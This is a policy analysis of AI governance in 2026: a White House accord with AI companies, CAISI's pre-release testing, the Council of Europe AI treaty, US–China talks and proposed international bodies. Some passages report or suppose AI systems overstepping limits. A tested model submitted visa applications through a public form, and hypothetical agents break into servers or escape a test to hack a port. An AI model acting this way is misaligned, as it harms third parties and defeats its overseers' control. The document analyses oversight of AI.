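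The name comes from an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of AI. The new term therefore covers the same technology as before.

### The four layers of control

The accord is one page long. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its commitments, which form four layers.

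| Layer | What the company promises | What the company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that they do not hack other systems | Which tests to run and which results are unacceptable |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
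| External auditor | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Who the auditor is, how often it comes and what it may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed | What happens if management disagrees |

Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's server during a test. The first layer should detect the break-in, and the internal team should find out why the controls did not prevent it. The auditor later checks whether the repair worked, and the board committee reads the auditor's report. The accord does not require the developer to tell the government, the public or the server's owner about the break-in.

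National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks and listed companies have similar layers of control. But a bank also has a public supervisor that can read its records and punish it. The accord has no supervising agency, penalty or government certificate, and it names no auditor and prescribes no test method. Companies promise to fix problems promptly and meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord sets no deadline for the first audit or the first standard.

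The external audit is the most useful of the four promises because it brings in someone from outside the company, but it is easy to weaken. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an AP report, notes that the largest AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and stop using them. An "independent" board committee is also a weaker check at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes.

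Zuckerberg signed for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Several others attended without signing, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, AMD's Lisa Su, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of Palantir. Microsoft and Amazon both develop large models, so the accord does not cover all the big American developers.

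### What CAISI receives and tests

The government's own tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has since changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported in October.

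Under these agreements, a developer gives CAISI access to a model before its release, often with safeguards reduced or removed. A finished chatbot normally refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, so testing it would mostly measure how well it refuses. Without the safeguards, testers can find out what the model can do, and so what a criminal could get from it by tricking it or stealing its weights. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the tests concern national security, that experts from other agencies can take part and that some of the work can be classified. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

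One of CAISI's newer tools is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with Scale AI. The questions, such as how to carry out a particular synthesis, have both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which generally answered half of the questions correctly, while the best scored about 67 percent. The models usually answered even when they identified that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

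CAISI has no announced power to delay a release. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which leaves the decision to the developer. A company might well postpone a launch after a bad result, if only to avoid blame, but it could also release the model as planned.

According to ABC News, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. Yet Britain has far fewer frontier developers than the United States. CAISI has also lacked a permanent head since its last director resigned after a few months, and his predecessor had lasted only days.

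CAISI has stopped publishing its safety research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. Two former officials told AP that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings, while others hope that a closer connection to the president will bring more money. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell which models did badly or whether their developers did anything about it.

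### What became of the May 2026 plan

In May 2026 the administration considered a draft executive order that would have required companies to give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump shelved the draft, but less than two weeks later his aides persuaded him that the government could not put off a framework indefinitely. The order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days.

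CGTN (2026) describes the resulting arrangement as voluntary. Officials can examine models that companies share with them, but they cannot block their release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order an important step but wanted the government to have the power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. Thirty days may be enough to find a dangerous ability, but it leaves a developer little time to retrain the model if the launch date is fixed.

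On 3 August the White House announced that it had finalised the testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the start date, Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The White House met the leading developers the next day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. CBS News later reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished.

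There is a good reason to keep the test questions secret. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, which makes their scores unreliable. But this does not justify hiding which models the framework covers, when companies should submit them or what officials do with the results.

### The NSA's request on cryptography

An episode in December 2026 shows how much the government can achieve by asking. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's secret communications and intercepts those of other countries, announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The NSA and two other agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but urged organisations to move to newer encryption designed to withstand both quantum and ordinary computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google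 and five other companies publicly backed that advice, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

The New York Times then reported that the NSA had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. The companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, quoted in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and were consulting it closely on what to disclose and when. They also stressed the need to act responsibly and quickly.

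The two companies did not announce a pause. They argued, "Slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries." The government got early warning and a say in what became public, which also suited the companies, since neither would want the blame for a wave of break-ins. They appear to have refused the request that would have delayed their research, but might have answered differently if the NSA had been able to issue an order.

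### Whether companies keep their promises

The accord resembles the commitments seven companies made to President Biden in July 2023. According to the Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, they agreed to internal and external security testing before release, partly by independent experts. Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* welcomed the commitments but found them vague or incomplete on accountability, enforcement and timelines.

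The companies' later record was uneven. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed up by then, using only what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI had the highest at 83 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may have had good security without disclosing it, so the public could not tell whether it had kept its promise.

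At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves. Four more joined later. The evaluation group METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, so by that count at least eight of the 20 signatories had not kept the promise that is easiest to check. It is much harder to know whether any company kept the promise to hold back a dangerous model, since each company sets its own limit and does most of the testing.

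The 2026 accord sets no deadline for company audits. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The administration has, however, set up a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and given it 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

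Ten days after the signing, the force went further than the accord by expecting AI companies to report incidents like one Anthropic had disclosed, according to Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic had told the State Department that one of its models, during testing, had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and the rest in August. Officials had processed none of them. According to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, the force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalty or means of enforcement. A White House statement cannot create a legal duty unless a statute authorizes it, so the new rule may be little more binding than the accord.

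### How a promise can acquire legal force

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) points out that the FTC could use consumer protection law to punish a company that breaks a public promise. The agency would have to show that the company misled consumers about something that mattered to their choices. The case would be fairly simple if a developer advertised that an independent auditor had checked its controls when it had hired nobody, but it would be much harder to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false.

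The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, and the company faces fines if it violates that order. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement. State attorneys general can also sue under their own consumer laws, which matters because an FTC loyal to the president may not want to embarrass companies over an accord he signed.

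Securities law protects investors in a similar way. If Meta or Nvidia falsely told shareholders that an outside auditor had approved its controls, shareholders who lost money could sue. They would generally have to prove that the statement was important to investors and that the company knew it was false or was reckless about it. Courts often dismiss claims based on vague assurances, so lawyers have a reason to keep the wording general. Any compensation would go to shareholders, not to people harmed by a model.

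A legislature can write the promise into law. The accord itself states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." California made safety frameworks a legal requirement, and the FRONTIER Act would do the same for outside audits of large developers.

### Whether voluntary rules help or delay regulation

The best argument for voluntary rules is that they can change as fast as the technology. National Law Review warns that a regulator's full list of required technical safeguards could soon be obsolete, and developers know things about their models that officials do not. Six companies can agree on a new test at their next meeting, whereas Europe's first harmonised AI standard took more than three years. But companies can weaken a voluntary practice just as quickly, and the accord gives no one else the right to object.

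Critics worry that such promises make laws less likely. A legislator who would rather not regulate can point to the accord as proof that the industry is already dealing with the problem. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the White House's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn told AP that it was unclear what government testing was for if companies were also setting up their own evaluators.

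The evidence on whether voluntary commitments delay regulation is mixed. When Biden announced the 2023 commitments, his administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the order three months later, and Trump later revoked it. Congress never passed the legislation. In California, by contrast, legislators could use voluntary frameworks as a model for mandatory rules. Voluntary commitments seem to delay regulation mainly where lawmakers were already reluctant to act. They would do the most damage if Congress blocked state safety laws and left only the accord in their place. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have had roughly that effect.

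## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe's AI treaty is an agreement between governments, unlike the White House accord, which is a set of promises by companies. Each government would have to carry out the treaty through its own laws. The treaty's full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. A framework convention sets out general principles and leaves the details to national law or later agreements. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 as the first binding international treaty on AI, but too few governments have ratified it for it to take effect.

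### What the treaty requires

Under many of the treaty's provisions, each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" (Council of Europe, 2024). A country that already has suitable laws can therefore keep them unchanged.

Articles 4 and 5 concern human rights and democratic institutions in general. Articles 7 to 13 contain seven principles: human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability and safe innovation. Some bind governments more strictly than others. For example, governments must ensure that someone is accountable for the harm AI does to human rights, but they need only promote reliability "as appropriate".

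Article 16, the most detailed, requires governments to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a tax authority used AI to choose whom to audit, for example, someone would have to consider beforehand whether the system might single out an ethnic group, record the answer and watch for the problem once the system was in use. The treaty requires testing before launch, and again after a major change, only "where appropriate", and it sets no pass mark. Governments must also assess whether to ban or suspend certain uses of AI, but they can meet that duty even if they decide to do neither.

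Articles 14 and 15 deal with remedies. A taxpayer the system selected should be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest the decision. People should also know when they are dealing with an AI system, again "as appropriate for the context".

Each party must give one or more independent bodies the powers, staff and money to oversee compliance at home. It must also report on its progress within two years to the Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of all the governments that have joined. The conference can recommend how to interpret the treaty and discuss additions to it, but it cannot order a government to do anything.

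### How far it could reach a frontier developer

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the treaty's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it later.

Three parties or signatories have so far declared whether they will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take other measures, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. Norway will apply the principles to companies, as will the EU through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

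| Activity | Does the treaty apply? |
|---|---|
| A public agency uses a frontier model to decide on benefits | Yes |
| A company sells a chatbot to the public | The government must address the risks but chooses how |
| A company develops a model that it has not yet made available for use | No, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| An intelligence agency uses a model to protect national security | The government may exclude this, but must still respect international law |
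| The armed forces use a model for national defence | No |

The research exemption matters most for frontier developers because some of the worst risks arise before release. A company could train a model with dangerous abilities and study it in a sealed environment without coming under the treaty. If it tested the model on the open internet, where the model might access people's private data, the exception for harmful testing would probably bring that testing under the treaty. The text does not specify whether a model that only the company's own staff use counts as "made available for use".

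The treaty also does not single out powerful models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that Article 16 covers AI systems in general and is not tailored to the capabilities of general-purpose models. Eight of the jurisdictions it examined had negotiated or signed the treaty, but this gave none of them a duty specific to such models. A government could still use Article 16 to address catastrophic risk, since an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people would clearly affect the right to life, but the government would have to write the specific rules itself.

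The treaty has no court or sanctions to enforce it. Article 29 requires governments that disagree about the treaty to seek a settlement through negotiation or other peaceful means. A company that broke the rules would face only the penalties in national law. The European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe, gains no new powers. People can still take a member state to that court if the state's use of AI violates their rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but they cannot sue a company such as OpenAI there.

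### How the text became weaker

The Council of Europe's 46 member states negotiated the treaty with 11 other countries, according to ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance*. Javadi, in *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us*, writes that the EU and the US led the talks, and that non-governmental organisations were shut out of the drafting at the request of the US.

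The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to cover only public bodies unless a country opted to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered too, in line with the AI Act, which it hoped to spread to other countries. Under the compromise in Article 3, a government can decline to apply the treaty's principles to companies but must still do something about the risks they create. Critics often call this an opt-in, which is slightly unfair given that duty, although each government largely decides what is enough to meet it.

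Negotiators also dropped other provisions late in the talks. The draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023 left every article open to further objections. A month later, according to Freshfields' *Legally-binding international treaty on AI* (2024), negotiators were still discussing duties to protect whistleblowers and the environment. Neither duty became an article. The preamble mentions the environment in one line, but the treaty does not mention whistleblowers. Leaving out whistleblower protection makes frontier developers harder to control, because their employees may be the only people who know about a danger.

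Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private activity and for national security to limit the treaty's effectiveness. National Law Review's *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* goes further, calling the agreement "more of a declaration than a binding treaty" and citing weak phrases such as "seek to ensure" in the treaty's article on democracy. That judgment is close to the truth for companies, but it seems too harsh for the public sector, where several duties are firm and a citizen would gain a right to complain.

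The concessions did bring in the United States, home to most of the leading developers, but only as far as a signature.

### One ratification out of five

Under Article 30, the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe member states. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports that the Council's treaty table showed only one by September 2026, from the EU. The Dutch record still showed one in late October, along with 21 signatories.

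The European Parliament backed the EU's ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. Ratification also required approval from the governments of the EU's member states. The EU deposited its ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention*.

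The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs but not towards the three that must come from member states. The EU joined on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately. When the Council of Europe says "all G7 members" have signed, it is counting France, Germany and Italy through the EU. Unless an EU country signs separately, the three ratifications will have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so if the last ratification needed came in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

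News reports often get the treaty's status wrong. Some say Spain has ratified it, apparently confusing this with the EU's ratification, but Spain is not on the list of signatories. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that Britain, France and Norway had ratified the treaty and that it would take effect that November. AlgeriaTech treats the European Parliament's vote as the ratification and counts more than 50 signatory countries.

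### What the American signature requires

The United States signed the treaty on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Its duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose before ratifying comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified that convention either, though its government has long accepted much of it as customary law.

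The duty is easiest to apply when an act cannot be undone. A country that has signed a treaty to return a stolen painting must not burn the painting before ratifying. An act that would defeat a treaty about passing and maintaining laws is much harder to identify. If Congress abolished every state AI law without replacing them, it would be acting against the treaty's aims, but a later Congress could still pass the laws the treaty requires. A government that deliberately used AI to destroy independent courts would more clearly breach the duty.

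So the signature does not oblige the United States to assess risks, report to anyone or regulate any developer, and it does not stop the president from challenging California's law. A government can also end the Article 18 duty by making clear that it will not join the treaty, as the Bush administration did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The Dutch record still lists the American signature on the AI treaty, with no declaration about companies.

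Ratification would normally need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. If the United States ratified the treaty, Article 33 would let it limit its commitments to fit the division of power between Washington and the states. On matters under the states' control, the federal government would have to recommend the treaty's provisions to the states and encourage them to act, even though the administration has been trying to override state AI laws.

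### "Expressive hard law" or a first step

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer in Washington, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", Portfolio reports. It is hard law because it is a treaty rather than a code of ethics, but for now it works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign can present themselves as supporters of human rights in AI, and the wording is loose enough that signing requires no immediate change at home.

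The theory helps to explain why the treaty has 21 signatures but only one ratification. The EU could ratify easily because it already had the AI Act. For others, joining means accepting the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually develop shared expectations of what members should do. Portfolio suggests that governments may be wary of this when their competitors are not accepting similar duties.

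Another explanation is that ratification takes time. North Macedonia signed on 8 May 2026. Its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised the flexibility that the treaty gives governments, much as Jimoh would predict, but the next steps are a legal analysis and changes to national law, according to the news site Meta.mk. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention of 2001 also needed five ratifications, including three by member states, and took two years and seven months to enter into force. The AI treaty will fall behind that pace only if it has not entered into force by April 2027. The United States did not ratify the cybercrime convention until 2006. By late 2024 the convention had 76 parties, though ICT4Peace notes that membership was patchy in Asia and Africa.

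On a more hopeful view, framework treaties are meant to start weak. Governments first agree on principles and a forum, then add protocols, which are separate treaties with specific duties. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) examined the prospects for a framework convention on AI before this one opened for signature. The treaty's preamble allows for "further instruments" on specific issues, and the conference of the parties may consider them. A protocol would be easier to agree than an amendment, which takes effect only when every party has accepted it.

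The ozone treaties are the biggest success of this method. Governments agreed on a general convention in 1985 and then added the Montreal Protocol, which set deadlines for cutting the production and use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals. Later changes turned those cuts into a near-complete phase-out. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, which gave them a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

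By contrast, governments have never added a protocol to the Council of Europe's own Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which took effect in 1998 with flexible duties and no court. France has not signed it. Independent experts visit the parties and publish opinions on how they treat minorities, so the convention has had some influence, but its duties are as general as they were in 1998. The AI treaty creates no panel of experts and leaves the conference to propose ways of involving them.

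The AI treaty looks more like the minorities convention in its subject, because both concern how governments treat people and neither deals with a quantity that governments could cut. A protocol limited to frontier models would have more in common with the Montreal Protocol, because few companies build such models and governments could measure training compute roughly as they measured tonnes of chemicals. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, and AI developers have no obvious equivalent.

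The Montreal Protocol also worked because the main producing countries took part. China did not help negotiate the AI treaty, so under Article 31 it can join only after the treaty takes effect, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

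## US–China talks, the United Nations and proposals for a new body

The Council of Europe's treaty does not bind the United States or China, where most leading frontier developers are based. An international rule that leaves out either country will miss much of the industry. Governments have tried direct talks between the two countries and have also worked through the United Nations. Since September 2026, some have also called for a new international body.

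### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

The Biden administration and the Chinese government held a round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue when they met in Beijing two years later, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The United States and China went a little further in Washington in September. They established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry described the same points but used the term "AI" instead of "super intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

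Neither statement limits what a developer may build or requires anyone to test a model. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese summary quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House did not immediately publish its own summary, and the more specific commitments come from American officials' statements before and after the meeting.

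| Commitment | Where it comes from | Published by both governments? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Statements after the September summit | Yes |
| Channel for AI incidents | Statements after the September summit | Yes |
| Greater cooperation on AI | Chinese summary of the Shenzhen meeting | No, only by China |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Speech by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 10 November, as an expectation | No |
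| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's television interview on 20 November | No |
| "Joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump's remarks to reporters after Shenzhen | No |

The military commitment would matter most if it held, but VOA did not find it in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent also described it in two ways. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Both countries' warships carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which the first version would seem to forbid and the second would probably allow. By contrast, both governments published the commitment Biden and Xi made in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

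Trump's "joint guardrails" are even vaguer. According to Frudd, Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Before the meeting, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### What an incident channel needs

The channel is the most practical result so far because the two governments can use it without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. The Indian Express opinion article *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* argues that quick communication about where an AI-enabled cyberattack came from could keep an accident from becoming a crisis.

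If an American developer's AI agents escaped during a test and broke into the control system of a Chinese port, the port's engineers would see an attack from American servers and be unable to tell whether anyone had ordered it. For the US–China channel to help, the developer would have to notice the escape and tell the US government. An American official would then have to contact a Chinese official with the authority to respond, and offer enough evidence to be believed.

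The September statements do not settle most of this. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end. A narrow definition could exclude the port, while a very broad one would produce so many messages that officials might overlook an important one.

The two governments would find it harder to agree on sharing evidence than to set up a phone line. A government that had ordered the attack could use the line to claim it was an accident, so the Chinese side would want to see the developer's logs. Those logs might reveal how the agents got in, which the American side would not want to share with a rival. Officials who already know each other may find it easier to agree on how much to disclose. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two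 governments should be in the habit of talking before they need the line. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

In a commentary in Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin raise the more basic objection that the leading companies do not supply the information the channel would carry. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the Super Intelligence Force, which has asked for such reports, is not a regulator. California's law would not normally cover the break-in at the port either.

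The objection is weaker for China, which has strict deadlines for reporting cybersecurity incidents, though the deadlines may not apply to a developer whose agent broke into an American port. Lee and Hedlin add that once Chinese developers publish a model's weights, they know much less about how people use it, so they may have nothing to report.

Each government could fix its own part of this problem without the other's consent. Lee and Hedlin want the United States to make its testing framework public and mandatory, and to have an industry association or government agency choose and pay the auditors. They suggest that China's internet regulator set the reporting rules and that technical institutes develop the tests.

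### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In 2023 several prominent people wanted the UN or a similar body to regulate AI directly. According to Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that by March 2024 the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too varied and relations between the major powers too difficult.

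UN members agreed to something more modest in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which committed them to start a scientific panel and a regular discussion among governments. The General Assembly set out the details in a resolution in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI, so the question Bessent says Trump and Xi discussed is outside their mandate.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The secretary-general proposes the members and the General Assembly appoints them. The Assembly approved the first group in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

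The panel's main task is to write a yearly report that brings together existing research on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The resolution calls for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, like those of the UN's climate panel, which reviews research and leaves decisions to governments. The AI panel's job is harder in one respect, because much of the best evidence about frontier models is held inside a few companies and the panel cannot demand it, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves.

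The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the next is due in New York in 2027. According to Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?*, the Geneva discussions covered familiar topics such as international cooperation and the role of standards, but participants kept returning to the question of who would test systems and share information. Philippe Metzger, who heads the standards body IEC, gave one reason for slow progress. "It's much more difficult to reach consensus," he told Tech Policy Press in *Can the United Nations bring the world together on AI*.

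Neither body can bind a government or a company. The General Assembly, which created them, can only recommend rules on AI to its members. The Security Council can impose obligations on every country, but the United States and China can each veto them.

The UN's AI panel could still have influence if governments came to accept its account of the facts. The UN climate panel's first report, in 1990, helped lead to a climate treaty two years later. The American vote against the AI panel makes similar influence less likely. China has been much friendlier to UN work on AI. Beijing gives up little by supporting this work, since the UN cannot order it to do anything. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China gains goodwill in developing countries even if its engagement is mostly for show.

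### The 20-country statement and Trump's reply

The idea of a stronger institution returned in September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real systems. On 22 September, during the General Assembly's annual meeting in New York, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, Finland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement on frontier AI. They warned of "serious risks to safety and security" and cited systems that had got around testing safeguards (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

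The signatories urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI models reach certain capabilities. The last function would be new because it would depend on what a model can do, while most existing rules depend on how much compute a developer used. The signatories committed themselves only to exploring the idea.

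Trump told the same assembly that day that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He repeated the point in Shenzhen in November, VOA reported, around the time he was talking about joint guardrails with China. The two positions are compatible if he objects mainly to an international authority, since a deal between two presidents leaves each free to withdraw.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

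Canada has the most developed government proposal for a new body. Prime Minister Mark Carney suggested in September that it be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and which he used to chair. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the "technology stability board" would evaluate models before release to make sure they worked as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Solomon discussed the proposal with ministers from the G7, the group of large advanced economies. He also called a meeting on AI safety with ministers from the G20, which includes China.

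The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its members are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. Although its charter creates no legal duties, national regulators act on the list it publishes each year of the banks whose collapse would do the most damage worldwide. They require those banks to have extra capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a surcharge of 1.5 percent adds $15 billion to the capital it needs.

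The board cannot impose that surcharge. The board is effective because the officials who agree on a rule can usually apply it at home. Members also review one another's progress and publish the results, and investors may avoid a country with a poor record. The board takes the same approach to AI in banks. In June 2026 it proposed 12 non-binding practices for financial companies that use AI. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that they will influence regulators, partly because the board took them from what leading companies were already doing.

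| What helps the Financial Stability Board | In banking | In frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members have power at home | Regulators can order banks to hold more capital | The EU's AI Office can order changes to a model; the main US testing office cannot |
| An agreed measure of risk | Capital as a share of a bank's assets | No agreed way to measure whether a model would escape control |
| A cost to staying outside | International banks need licences in New York, London and other centres | American and Chinese developers have large home markets |
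| A shared experience | The 2008 crisis hurt most members | Governments disagree about how serious the danger is |

Even with these advantages, a large member can ignore the standards. The United States missed the 2023 start date for the last part of the international rules on bank capital, and nobody could force it to comply.

The Financial Stability Board, on which Canada's board is based, leaves the inspection of individual banks to national regulators. If Canada's board is to evaluate AI models itself before release, it will also need skilled staff, large amounts of computing power and access to unreleased models, which developers or their governments would have to agree to provide. A board that only compared how well national authorities test models would be easier to set up, but the US testing office depends on companies' cooperation.

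The proposal contains little that would make the United States or China comply. Both could join, attend meetings and ignore the recommendations, or stay away. It could still help countries that want to share the cost of testing. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has said that Europe will work with countries including Canada on model evaluation and early warnings. The campaigners who wrote to EU leaders in November asked the EU to back the board, according to Uuk.

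The board did not yet exist in early December. Solomon said in Ottawa on 3 December that the need had become more urgent, days after Canada's government disclosed an apparent AI-enabled attack on its systems. Global News (2026) reported that he did not directly answer when asked whether the board was confirmed or still theoretical. "We're working with our allies," he said.

### Trager's standards body

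Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, published a more forceful proposal in Foreign Affairs on the same day. Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development for now. He proposes a body that would set safety standards, certify the countries whose laws meet them and name those whose laws do not. Members would trade AI technology only with certified countries.

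His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration rather than a treaty. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators stop financial crime, but doesn't inspect banks itself. Countries that fail go on a grey list or a black list. Banks face extra checks and the risk of heavy fines when they deal with a blacklisted country, so many stop doing business there. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

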